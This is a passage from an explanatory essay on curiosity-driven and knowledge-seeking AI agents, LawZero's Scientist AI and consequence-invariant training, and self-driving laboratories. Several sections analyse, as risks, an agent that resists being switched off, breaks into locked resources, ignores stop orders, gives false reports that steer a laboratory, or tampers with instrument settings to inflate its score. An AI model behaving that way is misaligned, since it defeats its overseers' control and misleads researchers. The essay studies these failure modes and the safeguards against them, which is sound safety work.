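The argument assumes unlimited computing power. A real system might be unable to predict the output of a complicated program it wrote, and a score that counted every surprise as knowledge would then reward it for running the program. Seeking knowledge may also not be the only way to prevent self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent can avoid deluding itself if its utility depends on its learned model of the world, provided the model is accurate.

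### Staying in operation

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. For comparison, they describe a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it can collect the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact.

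The knowledge-seeking agent must prevent the environment from changing its code if it is to keep choosing informative actions. It has a similar reason to protect its instruments, because without sensors it receives no more information. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make the agent somewhat more timid. It doesn't become a pure survival agent, though, because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything.

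These drives are instrumental, meaning that they follow from the goal because they help to achieve it, so nobody has to program them. The same reasoning applies to other resources, and the earlier examples show how useful each could be.

| Resource | Best information without it | Best information with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a second run on the unlabelled tube | 0.189 bits | 1 bit |
| A DNA sequencer, given two runs on the tube | 0.332 bits | 1 bit |
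| Access to the strain with much more enzyme, not just slightly more | 0.029 bits | 0.531 bits |

If the biologist planned to switch the agent off after one run, preventing the shutdown would be worth 0.811 bits to the agent. If the more useful strain were in a locked freezer, opening it would be worth 0.502 bits.

These drives arise only if the agent plans ahead and can affect the resource. Opening a freezer reveals nothing about the compound, so a greedy rule would score it at zero. A program limited to a fixed list of experiments cannot open a freezer or disable a switch unless one of those experiments does so.

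These drives also arise only if the score leaves out harm to other people. If breaking into the freezer carried a penalty equal to 0.6 bits, the agent would leave it shut. The drive to stay in operation depends on the score counting only the agent's own learning. If the score included what the whole laboratory learned, and a colleague could finish the work equally well, being switched off would not lower the agent's score.

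Finally, the agent has reason to acquire resources only while it has something left to learn. An agent that starts with 1 bit of uncertainty can expect to gain at most 1 bit in total, so its reasons to acquire resources weaken as the answer becomes clear. But they may never disappear. When theory A has reached a probability of 99.9%, another growth test is still expected to yield about 0.0025 bits, and an agent that values only information would prefer running the test to stopping.

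### When thorough exploration ends in destruction

Exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a theorem about agents that explore to find reward. Some of these agents act like knowledge-seeking agents during bursts of exploration. One of them, Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

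The theorem applies to agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. The theorem also assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

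The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence of actions after 50 attempts. In one computable environment, everything looks the same up to that point, but the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never made the attempt would fall short in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
2. If the opportunity for destruction keeps returning, the agent therefore keeps taking it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 independent attempts with a probability of 37% and 1,000 with a probability of 0.004%.

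Cohen and colleagues call the alternative outcome "incapacitation" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it became unable to destroy itself. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The same exception would apply to a system that people had confined to harmless actions from the start.

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction, which could come long after any laboratory has closed. But it also covers other events, such as an explosion in the laboratory, which would also have to happen or become inaccessible.

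A weaker version holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. An agent can avoid both versions by giving up asymptotic optimality, as AIXI does. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and gives a reward of 1 from then on. At the start, trying the risky action has an expected value of 0.59, so the agent tries it. After it has failed at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, which avoids further risk but may mean missing a large reward.

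### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

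The proof does not show that Mentee is safe overall, because Mentee could still destroy itself if it misjudges an unfamiliar situation while acting alone. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, so a biologist would be a suitable mentor in a laboratory only if trusted not to cause the accident in question.

Alternatively, the agent could explore while a mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise those actions, but they doubt that a mentor always can. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of steps simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when an agent proposes it.

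### Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

Practical systems can't consider every computable environment, so developers use cheaper measures of curiosity. These are common in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks through rewards. In a video game where the first points come after a hundred correct moves, a network that moves at random may never score. Developers can add a curiosity reward to the points:

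total reward = points + weight × curiosity reward

A simple curiosity reward is the error of a second network that predicts the next image. The error is large in a new room and shrinks as the network learns what the room looks like, so the agent eventually gets more reward by moving on.

This reward has the same flaw as the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent. Suppose the room contains a television on which each pixel is randomly 0 or 1. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 forever, and the agent may stay to watch. The table lists four fixes.

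| Curiosity reward | Why the television loses its appeal | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting only what the agent's actions affect | The agent does not affect the pixels | A remote control would let it affect them |
| Fall in the error over time | The error stays at 0.25 | Progress is hard to measure when errors fluctuate |
| Disagreement among several prediction networks | All of them learn to predict 0.5 | They may agree on the same mistake |
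| Error in predicting the output of a fixed, random network | That output depends only on the current image, not on chance | Each new random image may still be unfamiliar |

Disagreement among networks is the closest of these to expected information gain, because the networks stand in for rival theories. It also fails in the same way when the model is misspecified, as in the example of the chemist's straight line.

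### Musk's argument for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. Fortune (2023) reported that when he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he made a similar case in a podcast in October 2026, comparing humanity's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch from a distance and do not try to rule.

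The theory of knowledge-seeking agents gives this argument some support. An agent that destroys something loses whatever it could still have learned from it, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to preserve people, who keep doing new things. But the theory also shows why the agent's interest could fade, since repeated experiments tend to reveal less and less.

One objection in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) is that a curious AI might not treat people well, even if it found them interesting. Scientists find fruit flies interesting but don't necessarily treat them well in laboratories. They have also built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they found out. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the other half, or study simulated people because they require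 fewer resources. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that keeping people healthy and free is not an efficient way for an AI that values truth above all to produce truths.

These objections show that curiosity would not reliably protect people, but they don't show that a curious AI would certainly harm them. They are strongest against an AI with no goal besides curiosity. Alexander himself thinks that understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for safety.

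His other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Developers could reward an AI for exploring jungles and sending probes to distant moons, but many other goals would produce the same behaviour in training. One is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easier if the solar system were empty. An AI might also learn to value complexity and prefer random noise to people, much like the agents that watched the noise in the simulated grid.

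Alexander suggests building an AI that follows orders instead. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began to harm people. An AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to obey an order to stop, and it would have a reason to resist if stopping meant learning less.

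## Whether choosing experiments makes a predictor goal-directed

A laboratory can choose experiments by information gain without building an agent that values only information. Even so, choosing this way closely resembles how the standard rational agent in decision theory chooses: it has beliefs, values some outcomes more than others, and picks the action with the best expected result.

Expected information gain has the same structure. The outcome probabilities are the beliefs, the drop in uncertainty is the value of each outcome, and the experimental design is the action. A program that picks the strain with much more enzyme (0.531 bits) over the double dose (0 bits) ranks the experiments by their effects. It prefers a world in which the laboratory can tell theory A from theory B, and this preference is a goal by the definition used for the Scientist AI.

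This argument is correct, but it applies to whatever chooses the experiment. The Predictor only supplies the probabilities, and it would supply the same ones to a laboratory that wanted the least informative experiment. We still need to determine where the preference for information is located and whether the Predictor could acquire it.

### What LawZero's researchers have written

The researchers behind the Scientist AI have answered this differently in different places.

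| Source | On choosing experiments | Where the preference sits |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | A trained generator favours informative experiments, and humans run them | In the generator's training |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, 2026 | The system "rests in that ambiguity" when two theories fit equally well | Nowhere |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Audited code or people gather information; agentic scaffolds are future work | In the Scaffold, or in people |
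| LawZero, July 2026 | Separate code handles actions; agentic extensions are current research | In separate code |

Yoshua Bengio, Damiano Fornasiere and Oliver Richardson all helped write the first three, so the differences do not come from rival teams. The statements are compatible if the essay describes only the part that estimates probabilities. The essay is wrong as a description of the whole 2025 research cycle, because it says users have no channel for giving the system a drive to resolve uncertainty, and the experiment generator is such a channel.

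### The rule about training

LawZero's main safeguard against hidden goals is consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require that no part of training reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep.

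The Predictor may still learn to forecast effects. Training can penalise it for giving the wrong probability that a strain will grow, but can't reward it for persuading a laboratory to grow the strain or for the experiment leading to a new drug.

The reason for the rule is that a system is unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a chatbot's replies for harm to users' mental health. For the chatbot to do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. The theorem says that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is no greater than the product of two numbers:

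- the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error
- the largest factor by which training could raise that share

A training signal based on consequences could make the second number enormous, because it would guide the search towards the rare Predictors that bring about a particular result. Without such a signal, the second number should stay small. Nobody can calculate either number in practice.

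The rule also has a mathematical version. If two futures are equally probable given the past, swapping them should not change how the Predictor is trained, and an ideal Predictor's answers should swap along with the futures. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the released forecast influences the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. A preference for information might similarly pass the mathematical test, since it does not favour either result of an experiment. The rule as stated in words would still forbid training a Predictor on that preference.

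Experiments can feed back into a system in three ways, and the rule treats each differently.

### Selection by a finished Predictor

The first loop involves no training. A finished Predictor forecasts the outcomes of each design, the Scaffold scores the designs and proposes the best one, and people run it. They then include the result in the next question.

The Predictor does not change, so this loop can't break a rule about training. A separate rule requires the Scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria for every selection it makes. Information gain can easily meet that standard because its formula fits on one line, and a laboratory can remove the criterion by deleting that line.

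The loop as a whole is still an agent to some degree, because it uses each result to choose the next question. It differs from the agents that Bengio and colleagues fear in that people wrote down its goal and can read it.

A Predictor with a hidden goal could try to steer the laboratory by biasing its forecasts so that one experiment looked more informative than another. But these forecasts are conditional. They predict whether the strain would grow if someone exposed it to the compound, and the correct answer is the same whether or not anyone does. An election forecast is harder to keep neutral because publishing it can change the result. If the Predictor biased its answers about the strain, they would be wrong, and consequence-invariant training does not reward that error.

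### Training a generator on simulated gains

In the second loop, the training program rewards a generator for proposing designs with high predicted information gain. This trains the generator on predicted consequences, so it would fail the consequence-invariance test. Fornasiere and colleagues state that the test also rules out objectives based on anticipated future performance, as in planning with a model of the world.

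The test applies to the Predictor, however, and the generator is a separate network. The Predictor stays within the rule as long as the generator's rewards never change the Predictor's parameters. Training one network to do both jobs would remove that separation.

In the 2025 proposal, the Scientist AI simulates results for the generator's training as if every proposed experiment were run. This makes the generator's goal much safer, because its reward does not depend on getting proposals approved and it learns only to find informative experiments. If developers instead rewarded it for the information the laboratory obtained, it would learn to persuade biologists. An honest description of the 0.531-bit experiment might win approval half the time, for an average of 0.27 bits, while a misleading description that won approval nine times out of ten would average 0.48 bits.

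The argument that a neutral estimator can keep an untrusted generator in check is stronger for statements than for experiments. The Predictor can give a false statement a low probability. Since an experiment is neither true nor false, the Predictor has to forecast the experiment's results and dangers instead, and wrong forecasts can lead someone to carry out a bad experiment.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a restriction that is hard to reconcile with the 2025 generator. Under it, any trained component that selects tool calls, such as database searches, should count as successful only if it brings the Predictor closer to the correct posterior for the existing data. A new experiment adds data, which changes the correct posterior. Read strictly, the restriction therefore rules out a network trained to seek new information, though it would still allow ordinary code that ranks experiments.

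### Retraining on results the system helped to choose

In the third loop, developers train a Predictor on results from experiments that an earlier Predictor helped select. Of the loops, this one could most easily give the Predictor itself a goal.

Suppose a developer has two Predictors and keeps the one that makes smaller errors in use. The first gives the strain with extra enzyme a 0.5 probability of growing. The experiment therefore looks informative and the laboratory runs it. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a forecast of 0.5 is penalised 1 bit whatever the result. The second Predictor falsely reports that the two theories agree about this strain, so the laboratory instead runs an experiment such as the double dose. The Predictor can forecast that result with 95% confidence, for an average penalty of 0.286 bits. The developer would keep the second Predictor because its false report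 led the laboratory to experiments with more predictable results. After many such choices, the surviving Predictors might be very good at keeping their surroundings predictable. The 2025 paper warns of the same problem in an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

Consequence-invariant training rules out this comparison because each training run uses a fixed dataset. If someone later observes the effects of a Predictor's answers, those observations can be included only in a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary records with a source and date. Trying to manipulate future data therefore does not benefit the current Predictor.

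The rule also restricts what developers may do between runs. Bengio and colleagues do not want the results of deployment to influence which future Predictors survive. A company would break the rule if it ran several versions in its laboratories and kept the one with the most discoveries. To comply, it would have to compare the versions on a fixed set of past data, but a company under pressure to find drugs might not want to ignore how each version performed in its laboratories.

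Even if everyone follows the rule, the earlier Predictor still affects what the later one learns from. The safety argument assumes that data collection is neutral, meaning nobody has chosen the data to make a Predictor trained on them cause a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such data would be difficult to construct deliberately and very unlikely to arise by accident, but they leave this case out of their analysis.

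Choosing experiments for the information they provide does not by itself violate this assumption. As explained earlier, a Bayesian with the right model can ignore how a program chose its data. The more likely problem is ordinary error. The accuracy argument requires that a growing dataset eventually reveal everything about the world's causes that observation could reveal. The chemist's program that measured only at −1 and 1 would never meet this requirement, however many results it collected. If an early Predictor overlooks a theory, it may select experiments whose results never point to that theory, and later Predictors will then overlook it too. This makes them less accurate, including when they serve as the Guardrail, even though no goal is involved.

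### A design that tampers with the measurement

Selection can also fail when the score is wrong. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. An invented example shows that this can happen without a hidden agent.

Suppose a generator can propose 1,000 ordinary designs, each worth 0.5 bits, and one that changes a setting on the measuring instrument so that it reports an error 32 times smaller than the real one. The program that scores designs uses the reported error. By the formula given earlier for errors that follow a bell curve, it scores this last design at ½ log₂(1 + 32²), or about 5 bits, instead of ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The real gain is still at most 0.5 bits, and researchers using the reported error would mistake noise for evidence.

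How often the program picks this design depends on how strongly it favours high scores. Sampling in proportion to the score gives a probability of 5 / (1,000 × 0.5 + 5), or about 1%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score raises it to 625 / (1,000 × 0.0625 + 625), or 91%.

| How the program selects | Tampering picked in one selection | Picked at least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 100% |
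| In proportion to the fourth power of the score | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| In proportion to the square of the score | 9% | Over 99.9% |
| In proportion to the score | 1% | 63% |
| At random among designs scoring at least 0.5 bits | 0.1% | 10% |

The GFlowNet proposed for the Scientist AI is a sampler, which is much safer here than a maximiser, but the two differ only in degree. Bengio and colleagues note that changing a setting called the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. Raising the score to a power has this effect, and a developer who wanted better experiments would be tempted to do it. The Scaffold could also remove the protection of sampling by ranking the generator's designs. If it ranked 100 of them, the tampering design would be among them 63% of the time and would then come first.

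Sampling also only delays the problem if nobody notices the false score, as the right-hand column shows. The method in the last row is better. It loses no information in this example because all the ordinary designs are equally good. If some were better than others, a laboratory would give up some information to lower the risk.

An accurate Predictor would score the tampering design at its real value, much as an ideal knowledge-seeking agent assigns little value to falsifying its own observations. The tampering design gets the highest score only because the Predictor overestimates its value. But a program that picks the highest-scoring design out of thousands tends to pick one whose value the Predictor has overestimated.

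### Whether acting on advice creates an agent

People disagree about what makes a scientific AI an agent. Some say a model that proposes experiments becomes an agent as soon as a laboratory carries them out, because its outputs then affect the world. Others say that only how developers build and train the model matters, and that users can't turn a predictor into an agent by acting on its suggestions.

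Having effects on the world isn't enough to make a predictor goal-directed, because any useful answer has effects, including a weather forecast. Powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs for those effects, and will change the outputs if people start to respond differently. An honest forecast of whether a strain will grow stays the same whatever the biologist plans to do with it. But users and programmers can add this selection themselves. A short program that requests forecasts, ranks experiments and sends the best one to a robot selects for effects, even though nobody retrained the Predictor.

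Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different test in 2011, which the writer Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent acts on it. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. By this test, a program that ranks experiments for a biologist is a tool, and it becomes an agent when it controls a robot that runs them.

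Under the definition of goal-directedness in the Scientist AI papers, a ranking is itself a preference, so Google Maps has a modest goal and few ways to act on it. The two accounts differ mostly in terminology, and both imply that a ranking is safer if a person can decline to follow it. Gwern warns that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that the summary they see may leave out an important drawback.

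### Whether tools lose to agents

Gwern mainly argues that the distinction between tools and agents won't last, because agents will outperform tools. Part of the argument is economic. If a human takes up half the time a process needs, no improvement to the machine can make the process more than twice as fast, so its owners will want to remove the human. People working with chess programs once played better than the programs alone, but by about 2007 their opponents were increasingly winning by exploiting the humans' mistakes.

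The other part is about intelligence. A system that chooses its own data learns more from each observation than one that takes whatever it is given. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of the compound that stops growth, to within 1/1,024 of the possible range. Testing every step on a list fixed in advance takes 1,023 experiments. Starting in the middle and halving the remaining range after each result takes ten, if the results are error-free. Data collected by experts also don't show what happens after obvious mistakes, because experts avoid making them.

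Choosing data has a real advantage, but it can require very little agency. In the example, halving the range takes only a few lines of code. Gwern applies the word "agency" to a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine, ordering its training examples or controlling a robot arm. Most of these choices involve no preference about the outside world. The argument is therefore a good reason for a pipeline to choose its data carefully, but it doesn't establish that the Predictor must learn from the consequences of its answers, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

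Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it has all of a tool's options plus others. This holds if the agent can judge its options correctly, and Gwern does require that it have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The tampering example shows what happens otherwise. The program that picks the highest score gets 0.5 bits every time when it has only the 1,000 ordinary designs, but it chooses badly every time once it has one more option.

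The argument from economic pressure is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on definitions. A trained selector may beat simpler methods in complicated fields, as AssayFormer did in the Genentech comparison, so laboratories that want such gains will want one. But they can train a selector on past or simulated experiments without training the Predictor on its own effects.

In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025), Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan argues that larger models trained on fixed data will remain limited to correlations, while discovery requires knowing what happens when someone disturbs a system. Duraisamy therefore wants active AI systems that keep a lasting scientific memory, reward themselves for finding new patterns, and work in a closed loop with simulations and experiments. Duraisamy supports this partly with Gödel's incompleteness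 theorems, which show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove every truth it can express.

That support is weaker than it sounds, because a theorem about proofs has little bearing on how many experiments a biologist needs. The practical point that someone has to intervene is stronger and doesn't depend on Gödel. But as discussed earlier, the predictor need not be the one who intervenes.

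The lasting memory could be a dated record of experiments that anyone can read, which would preserve what the laboratory has learned without giving the Predictor a private place to store a plan. This matters because the 2025 Scientist AI paper treats a persistent state as something an agent needs to keep track of its goals, and so designs the system to start afresh with each query. The proposal to reward novelty, however, would conflict with LawZero's rule if developers applied it to the Predictor. Duraisamy does not want a fully autonomous system either, and argues that human judgement should be a permanent part of the design because experimental results are often ambiguous.

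### Limits on the selector

Even if a pipeline must contain some preference for information, its designers can limit that preference's effects. The main proposals for doing so protect against different risks.

**Short horizons** remove the reasons to acquire equipment or prevent a shutdown, but they also exclude useful preparation such as the calibration run. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed short horizons among the ways to make agents less dangerous. They would not stop the tampering described above, because its benefit is immediate.

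**Questions set by people** limit how much information an experiment can provide. If a biologist asks only whether theory A or theory B is right, no experiment can be worth more than 1 bit, so a score of 5 bits must be an error and ordinary code can reject it. If the tampering design still scored the full 1 bit, a program that sampled by the fourth power of the score would pick it only 1.6% of the time, compared with 91% at a score of 5 bits. A program that always took the highest score would still pick it every time. A narrow question also leaves less to learn as the answer becomes clear, unlike an instruction to learn as much as possible about biology.

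**Hypothetical worlds that exclude the AI** change what the selector can count as a gain. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to evaluate experiments in an imagined world that does not contain its computations and cannot affect them. A plan to alter the AI's code would then earn no extra score. The measuring instrument is still part of that world, so the laboratory would also have to assume that its settings stay as people left them. A design that changes those settings would contradict this assumption. Probability theory gives no unique answer to a question with a contradictory premise, so the system would need to detect and refuse such questions, as Bengio and colleagues propose. Predictions about imagined worlds are also hard to check, because real experiments always take place in a world that contains the AI. A related problem, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as still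 open, is how to ensure accurate answers about what would happen if the estimator gave a different output.

**Fixed menus** give the most direct protection. If people write the list of 1,000 designs and leave instrument settings off it, the program can't select the tampering design, however it ranks the others. If there are too many designs to list, a laboratory could instead list permitted steps for the generator to combine, excluding any that change an instrument's settings, run new code or send a message. The generator could then tamper with a measurement only through a combination of permitted steps that nobody had foreseen.

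## How much autonomy automated laboratories have needed

In self-driving laboratories, which have existed since the mid-2000s, software selects experiments, robots run them, and the results inform the next selection. Most choose from options that people specified. Their record helps show which parts of research need a system that pursues a goal and which can be handled by a simple rule.

People call very different laboratories autonomous, so it helps to divide research into five tasks:

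1. Setting the aim, such as finding a cheaper way to make a protein
2. Proposing hypotheses about what might work, or why
3. Selecting experiments
4. Running them
5. Interpreting the results

A robot that tests every compound on a shelf automates only the fourth task. FutureHouse's Robin does almost the opposite, proposing experiments for people to run.

### Adam and Eve

Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a robot that studies yeast, and had it running by the end of 2005. They gave it the task of finding the genes for "orphan" enzymes. Biologists believe yeast makes these enzymes but don't know which genes encode them.

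*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) describes how Adam formed its hypotheses. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes and enzymes, and standard software that searched for genes with similar sequences. If a yeast gene resembled a gene known to encode an enzyme in another species, Adam proposed that the yeast gene encoded the same enzyme. To test this, it added nutrients connected with the enzyme to a yeast strain without that gene and checked whether they affected growth differently than in ordinary yeast.

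Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The results supported 12 hypotheses for which there had been no earlier evidence. Another six already had strong support in the literature, but it was missing from Adam's database. For one enzyme, the researchers purified the proteins encoded by three genes that Adam had proposed and confirmed by hand that all three have the enzyme's activity.

One objection is that these discoveries were already implicit in the model and database people supplied. Adam's builders accept that the new knowledge was modest, but point out that the result for this enzyme may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

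Adam selected its experiments by a fixed rule. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, in work on one metabolic pathway the rule minimised the total cost of identifying the genes, and people only maintained and restocked the machine. In an earlier, partly manual version of this work, intelligent selection did about as well as people. It cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

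Adam's successor, Eve, looks for drugs against tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. Eve can test a library of compounds one after another, retest the promising ones, or fit a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure and use the model to choose what to test next. The selection rule favours compounds with high predicted activity and high uncertainty, much like the upper confidence bound described earlier.

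People designed the tests. For malaria, they replaced a yeast gene with the parasite's version in some strains and with the human version in another. A good drug should stop the yeast with the parasite's gene from growing but not the yeast with the human gene. Each test took one person about a month to build and cost about $15,000. People also had to start some of the programs by hand.

Eve found that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The parasite's enzyme was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human one. Eve made this discovery by testing a whole library of about 1,600 approved drugs without using the selection software, because Williams and colleagues considered the library too small for selection to be worthwhile.

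The evidence for Eve's selection method comes mainly from simulations. Williams and colleagues simulated the method on data from a completed screen of 14,400 compounds and found that, in the example they show, the cheapest strategy was to test between a third and a half of the library. Eve also physically tested three rounds of 96 selected compounds, too few to compare the methods.

### Robots that search for materials

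In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robotic chemist that drove between ordinary laboratory instruments and operated them with an arm. It looked for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments, chosen by a Bayesian search over ten variables, and found mixtures six times as active as the initial ones. People had chosen the ingredients, and the robot could only search for the best combination of them.

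The A-Lab, in Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 target compounds, nearly all of them predicted by calculations to be stable. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with similar materials, and a second model proposed a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Two more models then identified the compounds in the product.

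If none of these recipes gave a yield above 50%, an algorithm chose new ones. The algorithm was based on the assumption that powders react two at a time. It recorded which pairs had reacted and avoided intermediate products that left little energy to drive the final step. For one compound of calcium, iron and phosphorus, it found a route that left almost ten times as much energy for that step, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from earlier reactions, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

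The A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets in 17 days. Recipes based on published work produced 30 of these, so only six depended on choosing experiments in light of earlier results. Slow reactions caused 11 of the failures. People made two more targets by regrinding the A-Lab's products and heating them to higher temperatures, standard techniques that the algorithm could not choose.

The first version of the paper reported higher figures, with 41 new materials from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the materials was new.

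Much of the dispute is about disorder in crystals. In some known compounds, two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The Materials Project, the database that supplied the targets, contains only ordered structures, in which each metal has its own positions. It can therefore list an ordered version of a known compound as a material that nobody has made. A laboratory that tries to make this material may get the known disordered compound instead, and researchers can't always distinguish the two with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues think this probably happened with two-thirds of the claimed successes.

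They also criticise the reasoning. Anyone who claims to have made a new material should check whether known materials could explain the same X-ray pattern, not only whether the new one fits. The bacterium example had a similar problem when the list of theories left out the true explanation, DNA damage.

The A-Lab researchers Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. When they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and found the other four inconclusive.

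The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The A-Lab could therefore have made most of its targets without discovering any new materials. The two groups still disagree about some of the patterns, which Leeman and colleagues attribute to mixtures of known compounds. Szymanski and colleagues reply that, for each of the 36, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target.

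### Language models in the laboratory

A language model can work from a request in ordinary English. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues built Coscientist (unrelated to Google's AI co-scientist), which they describe in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). Its planner, GPT-4, could search the web, run code, look up instrument manuals and order an experiment.

In one test, Coscientist had to carry out two well-known reactions with the chemicals on a plate. It looked up the conditions, picked the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a heating function, so Coscientist checked the manual and corrected the name. Both reactions gave the expected products. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions.

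Coscientist was less reliable at interpretation. When it was asked to identify three coloured liquids from their light absorption, it needed a prompt to think about how colours absorb light. In a test at a remote laboratory, the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues saw this as a reason to develop automated quality checks.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave the language model GPT-5 a longer task: reducing the cost of making one fluorescent protein by cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, salts, energy sources and lysate (the contents of broken-open cells). *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures for this purpose.

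Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Ordinary code rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Ginkgo's robots ran the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, it designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

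Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff adjusted the experiments. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different results, so staff changed several stock solutions to make the dispensing more accurate. GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, and staff bought those that were commercially available. Before the fourth round, staff improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA template. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed records and the paper that had reported the $698 recipe. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because they were all made at once.

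The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving. In the earlier recipe, lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both for every reaction, so GPT-5 did not choose them. The procedure used about a sixth less lysate and two-fifths less DNA than the earlier recipe. At the old yield, these reductions alone would have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram, which accounts for half of the total saving. The other half came from cheaper ingredients and a 27% higher yield. GPT-5 did find mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA, although the better lysate may have helped.

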